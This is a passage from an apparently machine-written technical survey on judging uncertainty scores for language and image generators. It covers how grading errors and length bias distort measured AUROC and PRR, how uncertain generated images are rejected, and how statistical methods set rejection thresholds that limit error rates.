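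The loss is much larger for an accurate model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right and the grader flips 10% of the grades, marking 90 right outputs as wrong and 10 wrong ones as right. Of the 820 outputs graded right, 10 are wrong, so α is 0.012. Of the 180 graded wrong, 90 are right, so β is 0.5. The factor is 0.488, and a perfect uncertainty score has a measured AUROC of only 0.74.

| Model's true accuracy | Perfect score's AUROC, 10% of grades flipped | Perfect score's AUROC, 1% flipped |
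|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Both error rates are plausible. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) puts the usual accuracy of language-model judges at 80–90%. But in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), which required each model to put one final answer in a box, the judge disagreed with a person on only one of 100 manually checked outputs. Even a 1% error rate is too high for grading a model that is right 99% of the time, because about half of the outputs marked wrong would actually be right.

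PRR suffers in the same way. On the replacement curve it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it shrinks by exactly the same factor, and a perfect score's PRR falls from 1 to 0.49 in the example. Ielanskyi and colleagues leave PRR to future work, but the effect on the removal curve is also easy to derive. At every coverage,

measured accuracy = p + (1 − 2p) × true accuracy

The perfect score's average gain over random rejection therefore falls from 0.095 to 0.076. The hindsight oracle's apparent gain rises from 0.095 to 0.163, because it now also rejects the 90 correct outputs that the grader marked wrong. The measured PRR is 0.076/0.163, or 0.47.

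Since the factor is the same for every score, random errors do not change the order of the scores on a large test set. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) makes this point too, but also calls the measured AUROC unbiased, which its own derivation contradicts. Random errors do shrink the differences between scores. In the example, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.70 and 0.65. A researcher who estimates α and β from a human-checked sample can reverse the shrinkage, but the corrected figures are less precise.

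*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how much faulty labels can matter when accuracy is high. It tested two judging systems, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers from HaluEval, a set of answers labelled as hallucinated or not. At first, JEV appeared to make 30 errors and GPT-6 appeared to make 32. After human reviewers corrected 28 of the labels, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4, and the order of the two systems reversed on three measures of how good their probabilities were. The reviewers belonged to the research team and did not audit a random sample, so the share of faulty labels may not be typical. Still, four errors are too few to show much about how well a score ranks errors against correct answers.

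### When grader and score both depend on length

Grading errors distort the measured gaps more when they are related to the uncertainty score. The best-documented cause of this relationship is answer length. ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. Its usual version, F1, combines the matching share of the answer's words with the matching share of the reference's words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference was "1813", and the model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. With the common threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks this correct reply as wrong, as it does any answer of six or more words when the reference is a single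 word.

Sequence probability also tends to fall with length, so it gives high uncertainty to many of the correct answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong. It then appears to have detected errors, although those answers are correct.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. In a set of five short answers and five long ones, three of each are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If a grader scores the short answers correctly but marks every long one as wrong, it marks three answers as right, all short, and seven as wrong, five of them long. Pairing each answer marked right with each one marked wrong gives 21 pairs. Ranking by length puts 15 of them in the correct order and ties on the other six, which gives a measured AUROC of 0.86.

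Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real evaluations by testing eight uncertainty scores under seven correctness functions, using four question sets and four models of about seven billion parameters each. The ranking of the scores changed with the correctness function. Answer length, a baseline, was competitive with the other scores when correctness was measured by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

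To find out which graders to believe, four people checked each of 450 answers from one of the models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, the trained model used in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, agreed best with these people. AlignScore's grades did not depend on the length of the answer. The next best grader was the recall version of ROUGE-L, which ignores extra words in the answer. However, a model could exploit it by listing many possible answers, since only one has to match.

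*The Illusion of Progress* found the same reversal with different models and a GPT-4o mini judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three question sets, for prompts without worked examples. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
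| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Length outperforms both of the other scores on both models when ROUGE-L is used to grade the answers, but does worse than both when the judge grades them. EigenScore, which correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, also loses much of its apparent quality under the judge. The distortion is greater for Mistral because so many of its correct answers were marked wrong under ROUGE-L. On one question set, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge.

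Length can still help predict errors. In *U-Space* (2026), the median written reasoning for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as for right ones across all four benchmarks. Comparing outputs of similar length, as Agnimo and colleagues did, shows whether a score measures anything besides length. *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating language models, divided the questions in each test into four groups by length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.66 over all questions and 0.56 within the groups.

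### Model judges have biases too

A language model is usually a better grader than word overlap, but its errors are also systematic. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automated graders with human labels for 900 answers. For many graders, most errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations.

They trace much of this to the judge's instructions. A judge that accepts only what the reference supports will reject a right answer that adds a true detail. Asking about factual correctness instead improved agreement with people for most combinations of judge and answering model. A stronger judge did not necessarily have less of this bias. They classify the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, which asks whether an answer means the same as the expected one, as also testing agreement with the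 reference. Santilli and colleagues used that prompt for their Qwen judge. Since longer answers have more room for extra details, a model judge can bring back some of the length bias it was meant to remove.

A judge can also share errors with a score that comes from a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors built on language models scored higher on test labels produced by language models than on clean labels. This is a particular concern for P(True) and stated confidence. If the answering model and the judge make the same error, the model gives a false answer high confidence and the judge marks it correct, so the error is not counted.

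Ilia and Aziz measured how such errors affect the ranking of scores. They collected human grades for 300 questions answered by four small models, ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, and repeated the ranking with automated graders. With graders that agreed well with people, the truly best score had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. With poor graders, its rank averaged 4.4 across the combinations, slightly worse than the 4.0 expected from a random order.

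Random errors would not produce such a reversal on a large test set. The best score stayed near the top even with poor graders in three combinations, and in all three it was a token-probability score, which may share biases with those graders. Some of the drop is probably chance. Each combination has only 100 questions, so the top score often comes first partly by luck, and some of that luck disappears when the grades change.

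### Picking a convenient grader

These distortions can let researchers make their own method look good, deliberately or not. To test how far this could go, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the correctness function that most favoured each of 14 uncertainty scores and counted how often that score reached the top three. They compared the result with the average over several model judges.

| Score | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable grader |
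|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Every score except TokenSAR gained. Even with the average of judges, answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of cases, compared with the 21% expected from a random order. The finding that length comes last under model judges therefore does not always hold. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length for the score to use.

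One remedy is to use several judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each combination of judge model, prompt and random sample, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many reported differences between scores. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

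This averaging makes the result less dependent on one judge, but it does not correct the shrinkage. If every judge lowers a perfect score's AUROC to 0.74, the average is also 0.74. Taking the judges' majority grade for each output before computing AUROC can reduce the shrinkage. If five judges each make independent errors on 10% of outputs, their majority is wrong on 0.9%, and the perfect score's AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.96 for a model with 90% accuracy. Real judges share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

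Adding more judges cannot correct errors in the reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a corrupted "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada in November "last year", without giving the year.

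The other remedy is to choose tasks whose outputs a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with tests and writing tasks with formal constraints. These tasks don't need a judge, though tests can still miss bugs. However, the uncertainty score that worked best differed between coding, constrained writing and question answering, so results on code can't settle which score works best on trivia.

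### Small test sets

Even with perfect grades, a gap measured on a finite test set is only an estimate. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.599 for one score on 790 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.563 to 0.634. On the replacement curve, that interval corresponds to a PRR from 0.13 to 0.27.

When a model is accurate, the precision of the measurement depends more on the number of errors than on the number of questions. If wrong outputs are much rarer than right ones, the standard error of AUROC for an uninformative score is about 1/√(12m), where m is the number of wrong outputs. A model that is right on 99% of 1,000 questions makes ten errors, so the standard error is about 0.09, or 0.18 for replacement PRR. Measured gaps are therefore harder to trust for strong models, which make few real errors to rank and have a high share of grading mistakes among their apparent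 errors.

The rejection curve is least certain where the system keeps the fewest outputs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to limit the uncertainty. If the system keeps n outputs at a threshold fixed in advance, then

chance that measured selective risk is off by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test outputs and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points at full coverage and 19 points at 5% coverage. These are worst-case limits, and the error is usually smaller, especially when selective risk is low.

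Comparing two scores on the same outputs is more precise than these figures suggest, because an unusually easy or hard sample of questions affects both scores. The right test is to resample the outputs many times and compute the difference between the scores each time. Overlapping confidence intervals for the separate scores do not show that the difference is due to chance.

### Which earlier results hold up

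The results on multiple-choice questions and code are the most reliable, because the grades come from answer keys and tests. Grading bias cannot easily explain why none of CodeLlama's most certain programs passed on BigCodeBench. The speech recognition results are also fairly reliable, but the lower PRRs for translation may partly reflect grading by BLEU, which, like ROUGE-L, relies on word overlap.

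Sequence probability does worse on long outputs in LM-Polygraph. Length-biased grading probably doesn't explain this, because AlignScore showed no such bias when Santilli and colleagues checked it against human judgments. However, that check covered short answers to questions, not summaries or translations. The advantage of comparing samples is also fairly secure, because even simple word overlap showed it. The small lead of entailment-based scores is less secure, because AlignScore may be biased towards them.

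In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, token count ranked first on faithfulness as judged by human annotators, so biased automated grading does not explain its rank. Its lead of 0.01 over AttentionScore is too small to be meaningful.

The weak results for agreement scores on DeepSeek-V3 need more caution, since grading errors distort the results most for strong models. But if the model answered 90% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and the grader flipped 10% of the grades at random, the measured AUROC of 0.573 would correspond to a true value of only about 0.65. Random errors of that size would make the scores look worse than they are, but they would not hide a good ranking.

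For GPT-4.1, the high PRR of 0.855 for stated confidence on clear questions is some evidence that the grading was accurate. With 28 apparent mistakes in 539 answers, random errors in 1% of the grades would have limited even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones to an expected PRR of about 0.81. GPT-5, which graded the answers, may instead have made errors that agreed with GPT-4.1's confidence, and only human grades could rule that out.

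## Does rejecting uncertain images work?

Rejecting the most uncertain images can improve the average quality of the rest, but the gains so far are modest and the remaining set is less varied. Comparing the gain with an oracle's is also harder for images than for text. A request for a picture of a dog has no single right answer, so researchers usually grade a whole set of generated images by how closely it resembles a set of real ones.

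### Why FID has no simple oracle

The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception-v3 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. FID compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Lower is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

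FID is not an average over images, so the effect of rejecting one image depends on which others remain. Suppose each image has one feature, which is −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the other half. A generated set with the values −1, −1 and +1 has an FID of 0.11. Rejecting one of the −1 images lowers the FID to 0, but rejecting both raises it to 2. The two images are identical, so their individual quality gives no reason to reject one and keep the other. An oracle for FID would have to search through every possible subset.

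Two other measures, precision and recall, assess realism and variety separately. *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A ball is centred on each real image in feature space and extends to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images.

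Unlike FID, precision is an average over images, because each generated image is either inside a ball or not. We can therefore define a hindsight oracle that rejects the images outside every ball first. Precision is a crude measure of quality, since an unusual but flawless picture can lie outside every ball, but it allows a rough comparison with the results on text.

### From pixels to meaning

Most of the experiments use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image, often in 50 steps. At each step, a network called the denoiser predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampling procedure removes some of it.

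*BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) estimates how uncertain the denoiser's predictions are and carries that uncertainty through to the finished image. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces each trained weight in the denoiser's last layer with a bell curve centred on the trained value. The curve is wider if the weight could change a lot without raising the training loss much. These curves give a variance for the predicted noise at every pixel.

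In one common sampling procedure, each step computes the next image as a × (current image) + b × (predicted noise), where a and b are known constants. The variance of each pixel then follows the rule

next variance = a² × current variance + b² × noise variance + 2ab × covariance of image and noise

BayesDiff estimates the covariance by drawing about ten possible versions of the current image and running the denoiser on each. The uncertainty score is the sum of the final variances over all pixels. A faster version updates the uncertainty at only some of the steps.

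In *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, De Vita and Belagiannis (2024) measure how sensitive the denoiser is to small disturbances. At a given step, they estimate the finished image from the denoiser's prediction, add fresh noise to five copies of this estimate, and run the denoiser on each. The variance of the five predictions at each pixel is that pixel's uncertainty. They sum this variance over all pixels and four late steps, so the score needs 20 extra runs of the denoiser.

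Both scores compare pixels, but two images can look almost the same and still differ at many pixels. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, compare content instead:

1. Generate an image from random noise in the usual way.
2. Draw new last-layer weights from the same kind of bell curves as in BayesDiff, and generate another image from the same starting noise. Repeat this five times.
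3. Convert all the images to features with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.
4. Measure how widely the features are spread.

The spread is the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the features. If v is the variance of one feature across the images, the score is

generative uncertainty = ½ Σ ln[2πe(v + 0.001²)]

where the sum is over all the features. This is the image counterpart of semantic entropy, since it measures variation in meaning. But the score belongs to one particular starting noise, so two images of the same class can get different scores.

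The method redraws only the weights in the model's last layer. In ADM, one of the diffusion models tested, that is about 14,000 of 421 million weights. If a mistake comes from the other layers, every regenerated image may repeat it, and the uncertainty score will then be low even though the image is bad.

### Keeping 10,000 of 12,000 images

Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with each of two models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They rejected the 2,000 most uncertain images and compared the rest with 10,000 chosen at random. They also tested two scores that use real reference images. The realism score is higher for images close to the real ones in feature space, and the rarity score is higher for more unusual images.

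The table gives the results for the U-ViT model, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the share of the hindsight oracle's gain in precision that each score achieved. About 60.9% of the original images lie inside a ball, so an oracle that keeps five sixths of all the images would reach a precision of 60.9/0.833, or 73.1%, a gain of 12.2 points.

| Score used for rejection | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall | Share of oracle's precision gain |
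|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 | 0% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 | 7% |
| Denoiser sensitivity | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 26% |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 77% |
| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51% |
| Generative uncertainty and realism | 7.60 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 61% |
| Generative uncertainty and rarity | 7.56 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 54% |

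Generative uncertainty was clearly better than the two pixel-based scores but far from the oracle. Of the 2,000 images rejected using it, about 45% were inside a ball and so counted as realistic. On ADM, it lowered FID from 11.31 to 10.14 and achieved 20% of the oracle's precision gain, while neither pixel-based score improved precision.

Realism leads on precision partly because both depend on how close an image is to real images in feature space. Compared with generative uncertainty, it also reduced recall more, and its FID was worse on U-ViT but better on ADM. Adding each image's ranks under the two scores gave a lower FID than either score alone on both models. The two scores correlate only weakly (−0.27), so each can detect some bad images that the other misses. Realism and rarity correlate much more strongly (−0.85), and combining them helped little or not at all.

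Selecting images by the model's own likelihood did worse than selecting them at random. The 10,000 ADM images with the highest likelihood had an FID of 11.86, compared with 11.31 for a random 10,000. The most likely images were simple, with clean backgrounds. Sequence probability, the closest equivalent for text, is often a strong baseline, so a method that works on text may not work on images.

Backgrounds also affect BayesDiff. Kou and colleagues found that the images it rated most uncertain tended to be cluttered, and Jazbec and colleagues saw good images among those it rated most uncertain. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their own score from pixels instead of CLIP features, it also became very sensitive to the background. They judged this by looking at the most and least certain images, so the comparison points to a likely cause of the poor results but doesn't measure how much switching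 to CLIP features improves FID.

### Earlier results and differing baselines

Kou and colleagues reported small gains for BayesDiff in 2023. In four tests, they kept 50,000 of 60,000 images, and FID fell by 0.10 to 0.85. By the same oracle calculation, rejecting images by this score gave 2% to 5% of the possible gain in precision, which is consistent with the later results.

De Vita and Belagiannis report a lower FID than BayesDiff in three of four tests. However, the BayesDiff figures in their comparison almost exactly match those published by Kou and colleagues, whose randomly chosen images had different FIDs. The order changes if each method is compared with its own random baseline:

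| Test | BayesDiff, drop in FID | Denoiser sensitivity, drop in FID |
|---|---|---|
| ADM, 128 × 128 pixels | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| ADM with a different sampling procedure | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| U-ViT, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| U-ViT, 512 × 512 pixels | 0.85 | 0.10 |

BayesDiff had the larger drop in three of the four. Neither table shows which of these two scores is better, but Jazbec and colleagues tested both on the same images and found little difference on U-ViT.

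It is also unclear whether to reject images with high or low sensitivity scores. De Vita and Belagiannis aimed to filter out bad images, yet they write that they kept the 50,000 with the highest uncertainty. This may be a slip, but a later study, described below, found that images with high scores tended to be *closer* to real ones.

### What the scores cost

Generating an image takes 50 runs of the denoiser. The default version of generative uncertainty adds 250 runs per image, which brings the total to six times the usual computation. BayesDiff adds about 130 runs and the sensitivity score adds 20. Realism and rarity add none, but they need a set of real images and a network to extract features.

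Jazbec and colleagues found a setting that needs much less computation. They regenerated each image only once, in 25 steps instead of 50, and measured how far the new image's features were from the original's. On ADM, this gave an FID of 10.36, about 80% of the full version's improvement for a tenth of the extra computation. Even a single comparison of content was therefore more useful than the pixel-based scores.

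### When rejection raises FID

Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, tested rejection on flow matching, a method related to diffusion. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current image should change on its way from noise to a finished picture. In their method, UA-Flow, the model also predicts a variance for each part of the velocity. They carry this variance through to the finished image with a rule similar to BayesDiff's. An image's score is the average uncertainty over its most uncertain tenth, so that a large plain background does not hide a small defect.

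They generated 100,000 images for each of three datasets and rejected between 10% and 50% of them. To keep the comparisons fair, they computed every FID from 50,000 of the remaining images. Precision rose and recall fell on all three datasets. FID improved on both versions of ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, which has small images, it got worse as they rejected more.

The likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 images were already very close to the real ones. Their FID before rejection was about 2, compared with 23 for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. With so little realism left to gain, the loss of variety mattered more. Kou and colleagues had seen a similar difference when they sorted images into five groups by uncertainty. Recall rose with uncertainty while precision fell, but FID changed differently for celebrity faces than for ImageNet. They suggest that nearly all the faces were good enough, so their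 FID depended mainly on variety.

Lao Beyer and Karaman argue that the rise in precision shows the score can still identify unreliable images on CIFAR-10. That is reasonable for someone who wants one good picture, but less helpful for someone who wants a representative collection, such as artificial images for training another model.

The study also supports measuring uncertainty in CLIP features. Generative uncertainty gave a lower FID than the basic UA-Flow score. Lao Beyer and Karaman also tested a version of UA-Flow that draws several possible finished images from its predicted distribution and measures their spread in CLIP features. This version beat generative uncertainty on both versions of ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. It took 3.5 to 4.4 times less computation, but the model first needs extra training to predict variances.

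One way to find out what the scores detect is to compare the uncertainty in small patches of each image with the distance to the nearest patches of real images. The correlation was between 0.46 and 0.61 for UA-Flow and between 0.13 and 0.51 for BayesDiff. For the denoiser-sensitivity score it was negative on every dataset, between −0.57 and −0.32, so rejecting the highest scores would tend to remove the patches closest to real ones. This score was designed for diffusion and had to be adapted to flow matching, so the correlation may not be negative in its original setting.

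### Which images disappear

Recall fell from 73.8 to 71.9 in the U-ViT test by Jazbec and colleagues, partly because a single threshold removed more images from some classes than from others. Average uncertainty varied considerably between the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The smaller number of images can't explain the drop, because the random set was the same size.

Ranking each image only against others of its class would preserve the mix of classes, but each class could still lose variety. Lao Beyer and Karaman generated 1,000 pictures of hens. Most of the 25 with the lowest uncertainty were close-ups of the head or upper body against a simple background. The 25 most uncertain had more varied poses and settings, but also more distortions. The same thing happened with teddy bears.

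This could be a problem for a product that generates images from written requests. If a user asks for a crowded market, a score that favours simple backgrounds may reject good images. These experiments don't show how often that would happen, because they used models that receive only a class label or no request.

### Grading each image against a request

When an image is generated from a written request, it can be graded pass or fail on whether it shows what the user asked for. The hindsight oracle is then defined as it is for text.

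*Pinocchio* (2026) uses such grades from FineGRAIN, a benchmark in which people labelled generated images for 27 kinds of failure. Pinocchio is a separate model that estimates the chance that another model's output is correct, which for an image means that it accurately shows what the prompt describes. On 3,750 images from five text-to-image models, it had an AUROC of 0.736 without training on this task, which corresponds to a PRR of 0.47 on the replacement curve. When it was trained on images from four of the models and tested on the fifth, its average AUROC was 0.953, or a PRR of 0.91.

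The second result is close to the oracle, but it required human labels for the type of failure being tested. If the five models received the same prompts, Pinocchio may also have learned which prompts usually lead to failure. That would help with rejection on those prompts but might not carry over to new ones. Because Pinocchio is separate from the generator, its success doesn't show that a generator's own uncertainty could work as well.

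*SpatialBench-UC* (2026) simplifies grading by testing only the positions of objects. Each of its 200 prompts names two objects and one relation, such as a cat to the left of a chair, and the benchmark reports the error rate at different levels of coverage. These error rates can be compared directly with selective risk on text, but an image with the cat in the right place can still be badly drawn.

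Generated molecules offer a useful comparison because a program can check each one against chemical rules. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026), rejecting uncertain molecules increased the share that were valid and stable for both models tested. It also worked better than rejecting by likelihood. The share of distinct molecules fell by about 1%, so rejection reduced variety here too.

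## How is a rejection threshold set in practice?

A rejection curve covers every possible threshold, but a working system uses only one. An operator can choose it based on how harmful a mistake would be, which requires accurate probabilities. The operator can instead choose it so that the system answers a required number of requests, which requires only a ranking of outputs by uncertainty, or so that the error rate stays within a limit, which requires a set of graded outputs.

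### From the cost of a mistake to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Answering only in that case is called Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper on rejection. The penalty for a mistake is one point if t is 0.5, three points if t is 0.75, and nine if t is 0.9.

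Refusing can also have a cost, because the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, extend the rule to this case. If a wrong answer costs L and refusing an answerable question costs C, the system should answer when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With L = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if refusing loses no points and 0.7 if it loses two. If refusing loses as many points as a mistake, the system should always answer. A single threshold makes sense only if mistakes on different requests are about equally harmful. An answer about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than one about a practice algebra problem.

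Chow's rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated probabilities. Terven and colleagues show how much calibration matters. They had Qwen3-14B estimate the chance that its own TriviaQA answers were right, and released an answer only if the estimate exceeded t. They then calibrated the estimates on 500 other questions and applied the same rule. A right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. The table averages the results for t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

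| Estimates | AUROC | Coverage | Error rate among released answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Calibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |

The ranking did not change, but the raw estimates were too high. As a result, the system released many answers it should have withheld, and it scored worse than if it had refused every question.

An operator who wants a fixed coverage avoids this problem. To answer 70% of requests, they collect the scores of recent outputs and set the threshold so that 70% of those outputs pass. They don't need to grade any outputs, and calibrating the scores doesn't change which outputs pass if it preserves their order. However, this method does not control the error rate.

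### Limiting the error rate

To control the error rate, the operator needs a set of graded outputs, called a calibration set. A simple method is to pick the highest threshold at which the error rate on this set is acceptable. A low error rate on a finite set can be luck, so methods with a guarantee use an upper confidence limit on the error rate instead of the measured rate.

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, do this in three steps:

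1. For a candidate threshold, count the calibration outputs it accepts and how many of them are wrong.
2. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate, at a chosen level of confidence such as 95%.
3. Raise the threshold for as long as the upper limit stays within the target.

Suppose a threshold accepts 400 calibration outputs and 20 are wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. The exact binomial limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the highest true error rate at which 20 or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. Here it is about 7.2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula:

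upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

where m is the number of accepted outputs and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is too low. With m = 400 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 5% + 6.1% = 11.1%. If the target is 10%, the operator can use this threshold with the exact limit but not with Hoeffding's.

| Accepted outputs | Wrong | Observed error | Exact 95% limit | Hoeffding 95% limit |
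|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 14.9% | 24.4% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

A strict error target requires many graded outputs. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs to grade at least 299 accepted outputs, even if none of them is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on five language models. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it kept 85% of the right answers under a 15% error limit, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. The limit was easy to meet because the model's error rate without rejection was only about 16.5%. On TriviaQA with the same limit, the average test error was 12.6% when half of the data was used for calibration and 10.2% when only a tenth was. The smaller calibration set gave wider confidence limits, which made COIN more cautious than necessary.

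They also report that Hoeffding's limit sometimes kept more right answers than the exact limit, for example 92% against 79% for one model. This can't be a real advantage, because the exact limit is never higher, so it never requires a stricter threshold on the same data. The difference probably arises because they counted a trial as keeping no right answers if its test error exceeded the target. The exact method exceeds the target more often because it stays closer to it.

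### What counts as an error

A guarantee covers only what the correctness function counts as an error. By default, COIN counts a free-text answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.7. Its guarantee therefore limits the share of answers below that similarity, which may differ from the share of false answers.

Lee and colleagues sought a threshold that would keep the error rate below 25% with 98% confidence. They graded answers by textual entailment, counting an answer as correct if it implied the reference answer, and tested two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73.3% of the questions with a measured error rate of 15.9%, and Alpaca-7B answered 31.7% with an error rate of 6.9%. Both rates were well below the limit. When they graded by exact match instead, their procedure could not certify any threshold for either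 model.

Human entailment labels are expensive, so Lee and colleagues had a classifier label another 10,000 answers. The classifier's most harmful mistake is marking a wrong answer as right. They used the human labels to limit how often this happens and added this allowance to the error limit. With three quarters of the human labels, this method answered about as many questions as a version that used all of them and no classifier labels, slightly fewer with GPT-3.5-Turbo and slightly more with Alpaca.

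### Trying many thresholds

A 95% limit is too low 5% of the time. An operator who tests 20 thresholds and picks the best result has 20 chances to get a limit that is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%. In the example with 20 errors among 400 outputs, this raises the exact limit from 7.2% to 8.9%.

COIN avoids the correction by testing the thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stopping at the first failure. It can select an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it tests, which has a probability of at most 5%. The order must be fixed before anyone looks at the grades.

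Wang and colleagues' formula requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, this would make the procedure fail at once, because the strictest thresholds accept very few outputs. With one accepted output and no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 95%. For a 10% target, the search should therefore start at a threshold that accepts at least 29 outputs, and preferably many more, since 29 is enough only if all are right. The operator can choose this starting point from the scores, without looking at the grades.

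### When future requests differ

These guarantees depend on future requests coming from the same source as the calibration set. Terven and colleagues deliberately violated this condition by calibrating on TriviaQA and testing on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. They tested both the model's own estimates and a selector, a separate copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer is right. At t = 0.65, fewer than 35% of the released answers should be wrong.

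| Source of the probabilities | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimates, calibrated | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 16.2% | 45.7% |

Exact-match grading overstates the number of errors on NQ-Open. But even after a reviewer corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was −0.004, no better than refusing every question. The calibration had no formal guarantee, but one would not have helped, because none of the calibration data came from NQ-Open. An operator should therefore grade a new sample when the model, the prompt or the users change.

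### The cost of a poor ranking

A system with a worse uncertainty ranking must withhold more correct answers to meet an error limit. In the medical exam test described earlier, Qwen's error rate on English questions fell to 9.8% only when it answered just a fifth of them. The hindsight oracle could have answered 62% at the same error rate.

If a score ranks outputs poorly enough, no useful threshold exists. Lee and colleagues could not certify the 25% limit for GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single threshold on sequence probability. They succeeded with a score based on agreement between samples, and the system answered 77.7% of the questions.

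Without a confidence limit, the same problem can go unnoticed. Phillips and colleagues picked the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate on a calibration set met the target. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores brought the error rate below 15% only when the system refused almost every question. When the target was below 15%, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. A method with a guarantee would probably have certified no threshold, which is less convenient but safer.

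### Scores with few distinct values

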